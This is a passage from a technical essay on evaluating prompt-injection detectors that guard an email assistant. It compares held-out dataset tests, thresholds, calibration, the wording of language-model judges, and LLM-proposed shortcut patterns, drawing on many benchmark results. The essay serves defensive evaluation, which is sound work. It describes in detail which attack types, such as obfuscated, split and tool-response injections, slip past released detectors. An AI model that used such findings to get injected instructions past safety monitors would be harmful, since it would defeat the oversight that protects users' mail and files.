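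| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless email) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (overridden instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

A small drop in performance when a dataset is left out of training can have different causes. The deepset test has only 116 texts, and the probe does poorly on them even when the rest of the dataset is in training. SafeGuard's result looks like real generalisation, but a similar dataset in the training pool would produce the same result.

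Fomin points out that easy harmless datasets pull the average gap toward zero. The probe correctly classified 99.6% of Dolly and 98.0% of OpenOrca, two collections of ordinary instructions and questions that together supply about 20,000 texts. Those scores leave almost no room for a gap, and the two datasets matter little to anyone deploying an email detector.

The overall accuracy of 81.8% is a poor guide to the probe's results on Enron, LLMail and BIPIA. The owner of the email detector should look at the Enron row first. Accuracy fell there because the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe had not seen this archive in training. With LLMail left out of training, the probe caught 71.4% of its email attacks. On BIPIA, the probe was right 63.1% of the time, while calling everything an attack would be right 95% of the time.

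### Why one dataset can score 98.9% or 0%

InjecAgent is the benchmark's only collection of attacks inside tool responses. When it was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Fomin doesn't explain the difference, but takes it as a sign that cross-validation results can't be used to predict how a probe will do on a particular new dataset.

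The dataset's uniformity is a likely explanation. All 1,054 prompts are attacks, and they share a layout (tool definitions, a tool call and a response) that appears nowhere else in the benchmark. A probe that has never trained on this layout may place the whole group on one side of the threshold, and which side would depend on how the base model represents tool calls. Results from the larger Llama-3.3-70B fit this explanation. A probe on that model caught 28.7% of the attacks using activations from a middle layer and 64.8% using activations from the last layer.

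If that is right, the 98.9% is no more reassuring than the 0%. InjecAgent has no harmless tool responses, so a probe that flagged every tool response would score 100%. Someone would have to run the Llama probe on harmless responses in the same layout to find out whether it detects the injections. When a held-out dataset has only one label, an owner should also test the detector on examples of the missing label in the same layout.

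### Leaving out attack types, topics and periods

A detector can still learn about an attack type from other datasets when one is left out of training, so Fomin also left out whole categories. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both datasets of such requests were left out, which suggests that training on either one had helped with the other. Accuracy on indirect injections hardly changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%, and recall on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were left out too. The datasets labelled "indirect injection" apparently have so little in common that training on one does little to help with another.

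The DeBERTa study shows the contrast with a random split most clearly. Its model scored 100% on the random split but 75.5% on a test in which most attacks belonged to three types missing from training: obfuscated instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Calling everything an attack would have scored 66.0%. The test documents and attack phrases were also new, but the model still caught every attack of the familiar types, which suggests that new wording does not explain the drop. In a repeat of the experiment, all its misses came from the withheld types. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions and 18.2% of the obfuscated ones.

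Adding 24 examples of those two types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test built around them. But on another set of prompts with unfamiliar encodings, the share of harmless encoded prompts that the model classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The model had learned to classify encoded text as an attack, and the first test couldn't reveal this because all its encoded texts were attacks.

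Tests can also withhold topics from training. It helps to report misses and false alarms separately, because a single combined score would not show which kind of error the detector makes. *PIDS-Bench* tested DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a detector, on four specialised fields. The detector caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary, but raised few false alarms. On legal texts, it caught nearly all attacks but flagged about 25% of harmless texts, although that rate varied widely between training runs.

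The owner also has to note what stayed the same between training and testing. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector for trigger-based injections on Enron emails and tested it on other collections, including Wikipedia articles, with every document cut to 100 words. The detector's AUC never fell below 0.9996, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the wording of the Enron archive. But every collection contained the same kind of injection, so this result doesn't show whether the detector would catch a different kind. The study tests that separately.

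Splitting a dataset by time means training the detector on everything before a date and testing it on what came later. This comes closest to the situation of a detector's owner, who has to catch future attacks after training on past ones, but few attack datasets have dates. Piet and colleagues had to reconstruct a history for most of their jailbreaks. They used 188 archived snapshots of a website where people voted on jailbreaks in 2023, and drew ten jailbreaks a day, favouring those that had many votes or were rising fast. They paired each jailbreak with a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

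The rise in their detector's miss rate mentioned earlier, from 0.2% to 5.5%, probably understates how often it missed new jailbreaks. The site supplied only 76 distinct jailbreaks, and older ones kept appearing in later months alongside the new. The detector was also fine-tuned from Llama 3.2, a model released in 2024, whose pretraining data may have included text about the later jailbreaks. An owner who runs a time split should check the date of the base model as well as the dates of the training examples.

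### Signals that survive the split

A held-out test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the held-out data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show how well shortcuts can keep working on such data. They studied probes that monitor an agent during AgentDojo tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In one test, they trained the probes on two of these applications and tested them on the other two, which had new tools, data and tasks.

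For comparison, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without using the content or the model's activations. It had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications left out of training. In all four applications, AgentDojo inserts its injections at predictable moments, and they usually make the tool's output longer. When Kale and Vishwanath instead compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection, standard probes flagged a median of 70% of the harmless versions in unfamiliar applications. A simple baseline like theirs is worth running alongside any held-out test. If it does almost as well as the detector, the test hasn't shown that the detector responds to the attacks.

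The choice of datasets also limits the result. Fomin notes that if all the datasets were collected in similar ways, leaving one out makes the detector look better than it will be in use. If the datasets are unlike the deployed inputs, the test can overestimate or underestimate the detector's performance. For the email detector, I would give little weight to any average over public datasets and would instead use the results on the few that resemble a mailbox. None of these tests measures how well a detector holds up against an attacker who adapts to it.

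### When the owner cannot retrain the detector

A company that buys its detector usually can't retrain it and often doesn't know what data it was trained on, so the company can't tell how closely a public dataset resembles the training data. In the DeBERTa study, deepset's detector had been trained on one portion of deepset's own dataset, and it caught 98.3% of the injections in the test portion. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 36.7% of the same injections. A buyer who saw only these figures would choose deepset's detector, but it flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts in the study's main test.

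Familiarity with a public dataset usually raises a detector's score, so a poor result on one is a real warning, while a good result may mean very little.

One way to test a detector on unseen data is to compare its accuracy on public prompts with its accuracy on newly written ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for ten released guard models. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data. However, there were only 145 new prompts, and about half of them presented a harmful request as business or research, so they may also have been a harder kind of attack. A cleaner comparison would use new prompts written in the same way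 as the public ones, so that the two sets differ as little as possible apart from their age.

The buyer can also test the detector on the company's own mail from after its release, which the vendor can't have trained on. Harmless messages from that period give a fair estimate of false alarms. To measure misses, the buyer can insert newly worded attacks into copies of the same messages and keep the originals for comparison. A hosted detector may change without notice, so the buyer should record its version and the date of every test, and collect fresh mail after each update.

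## Measuring misses and false alarms at the deployed threshold

Held-out tests show how well a detector generalizes beyond its training data. The owner of the email detector also needs to know how often the finished detector misses or wrongly flags inputs in each category, at the threshold it will use. These rates are easy to compute once the test cases exist, but most mistakes happen earlier, in deciding what one test case is and what counts as a miss.

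### What to score

A detector in front of an email assistant receives whole emails, so the test has to put injected instructions inside emails too. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) first scored injected instructions from BIPIA on their own, then discarded the results because no deployed detector would receive the instructions that way. With version 2 of ProtectAI's detector, one group of harmlessly worded instructions had an average score of 0.523 on their own and only 0.070 inside documents.

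Biswas then scored documents containing attacks from BIPIA's full set and found that they scored almost the same as untouched documents. Many of the injected instructions were ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation. Biswas dropped these, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to give them low scores.

Liu kept the unrelated requests and found them the hardest attacks to detect at a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. Liu is right to count these requests as attacks under the email owner's draft definition, because the user did not ask for them. An owner who excludes these requests, as Biswas does, will usually report a lower miss rate for the same detector.

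*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes a different labelling problem. One set of its test prompts turned out to be plain requests for harmful material, with no injection in them. The paper's own classifier and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had both caught only about 21% of the set, which had looked like a shared weakness, and the paper withdrew the result. It's worth reading a few dozen misses before reporting any miss rate.

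For false alarms, users care about how many of their tasks fail. An agent usually makes several tool calls per task, and one flagged output can stop the whole task. The 97 AgentDojo tasks that Liu replayed produce 339 harmless tool outputs, or about 3.5 each. ProtectAI's version 2 flagged 30.1% of these outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. That is close to the 1 − 0.699^3.5 = 71% expected if the flags fell at random.

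### Writing test cases for each category

Public datasets rarely have enough examples of every category a classifier's owner cares about, so someone has to write more. *HateCheck* (2020) did this for hate speech using functional testing, a method from software engineering in which each test checks one ability with cases written for the purpose. Its makers chose 29 tests by reviewing research and interviewing civil society groups. Eighteen cover different kinds of hate, and eleven cover harmless contrasts, such as quoting a hateful phrase to condemn it. The models they tested consistently got such contrasts wrong.

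*HateCheck* generates most of its sentences by filling names and slurs into short templates, so they are simple and rather similar. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write the messages instead, 40 for each combination of test and target group. They used a second model to test whether particular statements followed from each message, such as "That text contains a negation." For harmless messages that negate a hateful claim, they removed the negation with a program and used the second model to check that the remainder was hateful. Of the 5,874 messages, 4,731 passed these checks.

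The filter let some bad cases through. One test is for harmless words that look or sound like slurs, but the first message listed for transgender people, "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!", contains no such word. The message is correctly labeled harmless but doesn't test what it should, so people have to check the category of a generated case as well as its label. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) cites two later suites: HateBench (2025), which tests detectors on hate speech written by language models, and Soft-HateBench (2026), which covers hostility that complies with platform policies.

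The closest equivalent for attack detectors is *PIDS-Bench*. It sorts attacks into six subtypes and adds 1,472 harmless lookalikes, which discuss security or system prompts without trying to override anything. Of these, 600 were written to fixed guidelines and 872 came from public collections. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 and agreed on 199. One detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the lookalikes from public collections.

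Test cases are less useful if their author knows how the detector works. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own benchmark, whose makers knew what their two new detectors measured, and adds a separate set of fifty business documents as a check. A language model that drafts test cases should therefore see the owner's definition and some company mail, but no description of the detector. For the email assistant, the categories might include these:

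| Attack | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email tells the assistant to forward files | A client asks the reader to forward files |
| A stranger's email tells the assistant how to word its summary | A client asks the reader for a short summary |
| A fake notice from an administrator addresses the assistant | The IT department announces a change to the assistant |
| An old message in a long thread gives the assistant an instruction | A security newsletter quotes such an instruction |

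The language model drafts cases for each cell. A program inserts each attack into a copy of a real thread, and the original thread stays in the test as a harmless case. Two people then label every case without seeing its intended category or the detector's score. If they disagree, the owner clarifies the definition or drops the case.

### How many cases are enough

A detector that catches all 300 test cases in a category could still have a miss rate of about 1%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

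m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300, the limit is 0.99%. Estimates are much less precise for categories with fewer cases. With 3 misses in 50 cases, the observed miss rate is 6%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 16%. Biswas calculated intervals by resampling the test attacks many times, which works only when there are some misses of each kind to resample. If all 300 attacks are caught, every resample also contains no misses, and the interval shrinks to zero width.

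These formulas assume independent cases. A detector tends to catch or miss ten paraphrases of one attack together, so 300 cases based on 30 originals may provide little more information than 30 independent cases, for which the upper limit is 9.5%.

False alarms need far more cases because harmless inputs are so much more common. Suppose the assistant reads a million inputs, one in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so only 90 of its 10,089 alerts are real, or 0.9%. In general,

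share of alerts that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Raising recall to 100% would add ten real alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. At 0.01%, nearly half of the alerts would be real, but by the rule above, the owner would need about 30,000 harmless inputs without a single flag to show that the rate is that low. Ordinary company mail can supply them fairly cheaply, since almost all of it is harmless and people only need to read the messages that the detector flags.

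The average rate on company mail can still hide a group of messages that the detector nearly always gets wrong. In Liu's tests, the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. *The Mirror Design Pattern* reports that the same detector flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quoted or discussed attacks. A company whose security team uses the assistant should report the rate for that team's mail separately.

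### Carrying a threshold to new inputs

An owner usually chooses a threshold using whatever data are available and then keeps it as the inputs change. Biswas measured the effect of this on ProtectAI's version 2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each detector's threshold was the score that only 1% of deepset's harmless prompts exceeded. There are 399 such prompts, so each threshold depended on about four prompts with the highest scores. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1.

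Biswas then applied these thresholds unchanged to five kinds of input. Four contain attacks, and the fifth, NotInject, contains only harmless prompts. In the table, "harmful text" means scams or misinformation inserted into a BIPIA document, and "changed output" means an instruction that changes how the assistant answers, such as by making it reply in another language.

| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
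|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: deepset's direct attacks | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Missed: jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Missed: harmful text in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Missed: changed output in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Flagged: harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Flagged: NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The miss rate ranges from 1% to 97%, and the false-positive rate doesn't stay at 1% either. Some of the figures are rough. The harmful-text set has only 60 attacks, so the 95% interval around its 21.7% figure runs from 11.7% to 33.3%.

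Changing the threshold would not fix ProtectAI's detector on the BIPIA documents. When Biswas reset it to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the detector missed 98.3% of the attacks with harmful text and 99.3% of those that change the output. Its AUC was 0.44 on the former and 0.42 on the latter, so it tended to score harmless documents higher than attacks. Biswas also had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge the same documents. At its own carried-over threshold, the model missed 80.5% of the attacks that change the output, but its AUC on them was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would probably let it catch more of these attacks with an acceptable number of false alarms. Reporting the AUC for each category alongside the miss rate helps an owner tell a badly placed threshold from a detector that can't separate attacks from harmless inputs.

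Retraining can move the best threshold even when the data stay the same. *PIDS-Bench* trained a DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. None of its three trained designs had a threshold that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the lookalikes from public collections. The lowest rate for any design averaged 22.6%.

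### How confident the misses are

A company might hope to catch some missed attacks by having a person review emails that score just below the threshold. Biswas's severity measure is a way of checking whether this could work. If M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the detector's score for attack i, severity is

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks in M.

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector on every set with at least ten misses. The detectors gave the missed attacks scores near zero, much like those of safe inputs.

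The low thresholds account for much of this result. A missed attack has a score below the threshold t, so S must be above 1 − t. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) has a threshold of 0.004, so its S could not have been lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the misses had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, which is two to thirty times below the thresholds. This gap is better evidence than S that the misses were not borderline. At a threshold of 0.5, S could range from 0.5 to 1 and would be more informative.

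Calibration is the usual way to check whether a score can be read as a probability. If a detector is well calibrated, about 20% of the inputs that it scores at 0.2 are attacks. To calculate the expected calibration error, a program sorts N inputs into bins by score and computes

Σ (n_b/N) · |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b. For Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on documents with harmful text, this pooled error was 0.062, which looks good. When Biswas included only the attacks, whose true label is always 1, the error was 0.907.

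The pooled figure is low because the set has 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks. Even if the detector had scored every attack at zero, the attacks would have added only 60/838 = 0.072 to the pooled error. In real mail with one attack in 10,000, they would add at most 0.0001. The attack-only figure is the average of 1 − p over the attacks, so their average score p was 0.093.

Biswas describes the higher figure as miscalibration, which is a little misleading. A detector that scored all 838 documents at 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its attack-only error would be 0.928 and it would be useless for finding attacks. Pooled calibration measures whether scores match frequencies, so an owner who wants to know whether attacks get high scores has to look at the attacks separately.

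Prompt Guard 2 (86M) caught 78.3% of these attacks at its threshold of 0.004, but it would have missed at least 81% of them at the common default of 0.5. If more than 19% had scored 0.5 or higher, the average score would have been above 0.093.

A missed attack does harm only if it works on the assistant. Biswas gave the injected documents to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any other defence, and 41% of the attacks worked. The rate was 38% for the attacks that ProtectAI's detector had missed and 46% for those it had caught. That difference could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the detector missed mainly weak attacks. Far fewer attacks may work on an assistant with several defences. Hashmi and colleagues found that 0.814% of entries fully succeeded in the first phase of the LLMail contest, whose targets had such defences, and 0.337% in the second.

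### What released detectors catch

Fomin ran several released detectors and a language model judge on the benchmark of 105,000 texts. The table gives the share of each category that they flagged.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
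| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |

For an email assistant, it is useful to compare each detector's recall on indirect injections with its false-positive rate. The judge flagged 7.1% of indirect injections and 4.4% of harmless texts, so it did only slightly better than flagging texts at random. ProtectAI's detector was not much better, while Deepset's flagged so many harmless texts that it would block most of a company's mail. Prompt Guard 2 has by far the best balance in this table, although it still missed more than 60% of indirect injections.

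Liu's October 2026 comparison includes several newer detectors released that year, some of them designed for agents. Besides AgentDojo and BIPIA, Liu used τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and inserted published attack instructions into τ-bench's product names. The table shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would stop at its default threshold and its recall on three benchmarks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

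| Detector | Tasks stopped | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor-1.5B (2026) | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
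| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Horizon-Labs' detector is the best of Liu's fifteen on both agent benchmarks, and the newer detectors improve on ProtectAI's. But a detector's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recall, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For false-positive rates on the agent benchmarks, τ was 0.67. A buyer can therefore put some trust in published false-positive rates on tool outputs, but needs to test recall on its own categories. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the test, so recall at a threshold chosen in advance would probably differ somewhat.

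### How a judge's wording changes its results

The 7.1% for the language model judge depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Here are the full results for the four wordings mentioned earlier, which Fomin tested with Llama-3.1-8B on a smaller set of 10,054 indirect injections and harmless texts.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
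| Original wording, without examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the judge the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack clearly improved the judge, which caught twice as many injections and raised fewer false alarms. The security analyst role mostly made the judge more likely to flag any input. With that wording, it flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which makes it unusable for an email assistant, although its average false alarm rate of 18.9% might have looked tolerable. Fomin also asked the judge to reason before answering, but on adversarial inputs its output was always cut off before it reached a verdict.

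Fomin treats each wording as a fixed operating point, because the judge returns only a verdict. Liu and Biswas instead read the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its first word, which gives a score that an owner can threshold. Liu also gave the judge the user's request. Under these conditions, the same Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections and 78.3% of those in τ-bench at a 1% false-positive rate. The attacks were different from Fomin's, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the wording and the extra information.

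A judge's instructions also affect which categories it covers. In the prompt, Liu asks the judge about actions and tells it not to flag ordinary requests between people. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B caught 61% to 69% of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change how the assistant does the user's task. Liu did not try other wordings, so it is unclear whether the prompt caused this difference. All these judges are small models from 2024. An owner who wants to use a current model should test several wordings on one half of the labelled cases and report the results of the best one on the other half, because its score on the first half will be partly due to luck.

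### The best detector depends on the test

Akinrele and Gowda studied how the choice of test set and performance measure changes which detector looks best. They trained detectors on 694 prompts, repeated this with three different samples, and fixed each threshold using validation data from the same sources. The detectors included a word-frequency model, a classifier using sentence embeddings, and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Some also used handwritten rules that look for signs such as attempts to override instructions. The table shows the best detectors by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts, and by recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

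| Test set | Highest macro-F1 | Highest recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa, 0.954 | DeBERTa, 74.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 0.753 | RoBERTa with rules, 45.6% |
| Injections and NotInject's harmless prompts | Word frequencies, 0.808 | DeBERTa, 35.2% |
| Qualifire's injection benchmark | Embeddings with rules, 0.730 | RoBERTa with rules, 11.8% |

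The best detector varies by test set, and on every test set it also differs between the two measures. Some of these differences are probably noise. On the set that includes NotInject, DeBERTa's recall was 12 percentage points higher than the word-frequency model's, but its standard deviation across the three training samples was 19 points. NotInject has 339 prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only three false alarms.

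The gap between the two kinds of measure is too large to be noise. The word-frequency model had an AUC of 0.92 on that set, but caught only 23.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses ProtectAI's version 2. On Qualifire's benchmark, it caught more attacks at a 5% false-positive rate than any detector they had trained, but on the set with NotInject, it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. An owner choosing between detectors should decide how many false alarms the company can tolerate, then compare recall at that rate on each category of its own test cases.

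## Having a language model propose what the detector relies on

Miss rates and false-positive rates for each category show where the detector fails, but not which properties of the text are responsible. A language model can suggest hundreds of explanations in an hour. Most will be wrong, but this does little harm as long as each one can be tested. The investigator can look for explanations in the training data, which show what the detector could have learned, or in the detector's errors, which show where it went wrong.

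### From guesses to executable tests

The most thorough method for training data is UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to find patterns in sentence pairs and film reviews. It takes 5,000 training examples, balanced across the labels, and divides them into batches of 40. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reads each batch along with a definition of the task and proposes up to five surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a description, a short justification and a line of Python that returns true if a text has the pattern. This produced 625 patterns for the sentence pairs.

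Many of these were duplicates or contained faulty code. Removing near-identical descriptions left 395. A program then ran each line of code on the examples that had inspired it, and a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, judged from the results whether the code matched its description. GPT-4o rewrote any code that didn't match. After two rounds, 301 patterns remained. A final merge combined patterns with similar wording only if they also returned true on mostly the same examples, which left 172 for statistical screening. Model fees up to this point were about $2.40. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the new model's raw proposals included nine of the ten patterns selected at the end of the GPT-4o run.

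GPT-4o sees the examples without their labels. With labels, it would look for anything that separates the two groups, and among 40 texts something always does so by chance. Hiding the labels also keeps the later tests valid. GPT-4o reads all 5,000 examples, including those that the program later uses as held-out data, but it hasn't seen the held-out labels, so they are still new evidence. This protection is weaker for attack data because a language model can recognise most attacks without a label. The owner of an attack detector would do better to show the model only part of the data and keep the rest for testing.

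Code gives the same answer every time and takes little compute to run on 100,000 texts, whereas different judges will apply a description like "uses forceful language" differently. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how often language models agreed with code about whether texts had each of ten simple patterns. Qwen3-32B agreed 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions, and a small Gemini model agreed 58.2% of the time on those. Even a 6% error rate is a serious problem for rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in 2% of texts and the judge is wrong about 6% of all texts, about three quarters of the texts it flags won't have the pattern.

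The code can still differ from its description. Ravuru and Srivastava list a film-review pattern described as "favorite" or "favorites" in a negated context. Its code matches any review that contains either word and also has the letters "no" or "not" anywhere, even inside *know* or *another*. Almost any long review contains those letters, so in practice the code detects the word *favorite*, which would explain why the pattern predicted a favourable review. Qwen3-32B had approved this code. An owner should read the code, and some of the texts it matches, before relying on a description.

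### Screening the candidates

Suppose an investigator studying the email detector's training data proposes the test "contains the word *ignore*". A program runs the test on 2,500 attacks and 2,500 harmless prompts and gets these results, which are invented.

| | Contains *ignore* | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |

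Precision is the share of matching texts that are attacks, here 500/550, or 91%. Coverage is the share of attacks that match, 500/2,500, or 20%. The odds ratio compares the odds of a match among attacks with the odds among harmless prompts:

(500/2,000) / (50/2,450) = 12.25.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. Unlike the odds ratio, precision depends on how common attacks are. In a mailbox where one email in 10,000 was an attack and the word appeared in the same share of each class as it does here, precision would fall to 0.1%, while the odds ratio would stay at 12.25.

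Fisher's exact test calculates the probability of getting a table at least this uneven if the word had nothing to do with the label, with the row and column totals held fixed. In that case, the 550 matching texts should split roughly evenly, and the chance of finding 500 or more of them among the attacks is practically zero. The test matters more for rare patterns. If a pattern matches only six texts and all six are attacks, the odds ratio is infinite, but the two-sided probability is about 3%.

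UNMASK tested 172 patterns against three labels on the sentence pairs, or 516 combinations, and a 5% cutoff could let through about 26 by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k/m,

and accepts the first k results. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to about 5%.

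UNMASK runs this screen on 70% of the examples and repeats it on the other 30%. A pattern has to be significant both times, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. In the invented example, the held-out part would contain about 150 attacks and 15 harmless prompts with the word *ignore*, which is more than enough for the second test. The program then ranks the patterns that pass by a combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision, keeps one from each set of patterns that tend to occur together, and returns the top ten.

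One of UNMASK's optional filters drops any pattern found in more than 90% of the texts with a given label, on the assumption that such a pattern is part of what the label means. But if most attacks in a dataset come from a few templates, nearly all of them may share wording that has nothing to do with the definition of an attack. A detector trained on them would almost certainly learn that wording. The filter could discard the very patterns the detector's owner is looking for, so the owner should read what it removes.

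Replicating a pattern on held-out data guards against chance but not against quirks in how the data was collected. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part, naming a Hogwarts house from *Harry Potter* predicted a preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 3.6 on the held-out data. They attribute this to the topics that happened to be in the dataset. A random split puts such topics on both sides, as it does with attack templates.

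### What the odds ratio leaves open

The table for *ignore* contains no detector scores, so it can't show whether the detector relies on the word. The detector may instead rely on other words that occur in the same attacks, or on traces of the dataset the attacks came from.

Detectors differ in how they respond to the same suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides NotInject's harmless prompts by whether they contain one, two or three words typical of attacks. The false-positive rate of the guard model Granite rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. The study's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts. Each group has only 113 prompts, so Granite's 10.62% is 12 false alarms. Prompts with three such words may also differ from the others in other ways.

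UNMASK includes a check that needs only predictions the classifier has already made, on examples that have the pattern but not the label that usually goes with it. For the email detector, these are the 50 harmless prompts containing *ignore*. If the detector flags 15 of them (30%) but only 49 of the other 2,450 harmless prompts (2%), that would suggest it relies on the word. The owner can make the same comparison among attacks, since a detector that relies on *ignore* should miss more of the attacks without it.

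A large difference is a good reason to investigate further, but harmless prompts containing *ignore* may also be more likely to discuss security, and the detector may respond to that topic instead of the word. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, all ten sentence-pair patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that the editing experiments later ruled out.

### Why counting words is not enough

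An owner could skip the language model and simply count which words go with the attack label. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word w and a label y it is

PMI(w, y) = log [P(w, y) / (P(w) · P(y))],

which is high when the two occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with a ranking of words by PMI on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Annotators had marked comments that mention any of eight identity groups, because toxicity classifiers often treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight groups. UNMASK's ten patterns covered six, missing only *male* and *female*, although UNMASK had no access to the identity annotations.

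UNMASK probably did better because one of its tests can combine many related words. A single religious or ethnic term predicts toxicity less strongly than an insult does, so it ranks low on a list of words, but a test for any such term matches many more comments. The word counts mostly found legitimate evidence, such as insults, and missed the shortcut of relying on identity terms. However, the comparison covers only the top ten words, and a longer list might have included some of these terms. UNMASK also listed some legitimate evidence. One of its ten patterns was a test for derogatory words such as *idiot* and *stupid*, even though the prompt specifies patterns that are irrelevant to the task, so the owner still has to sort shortcuts from real evidence.

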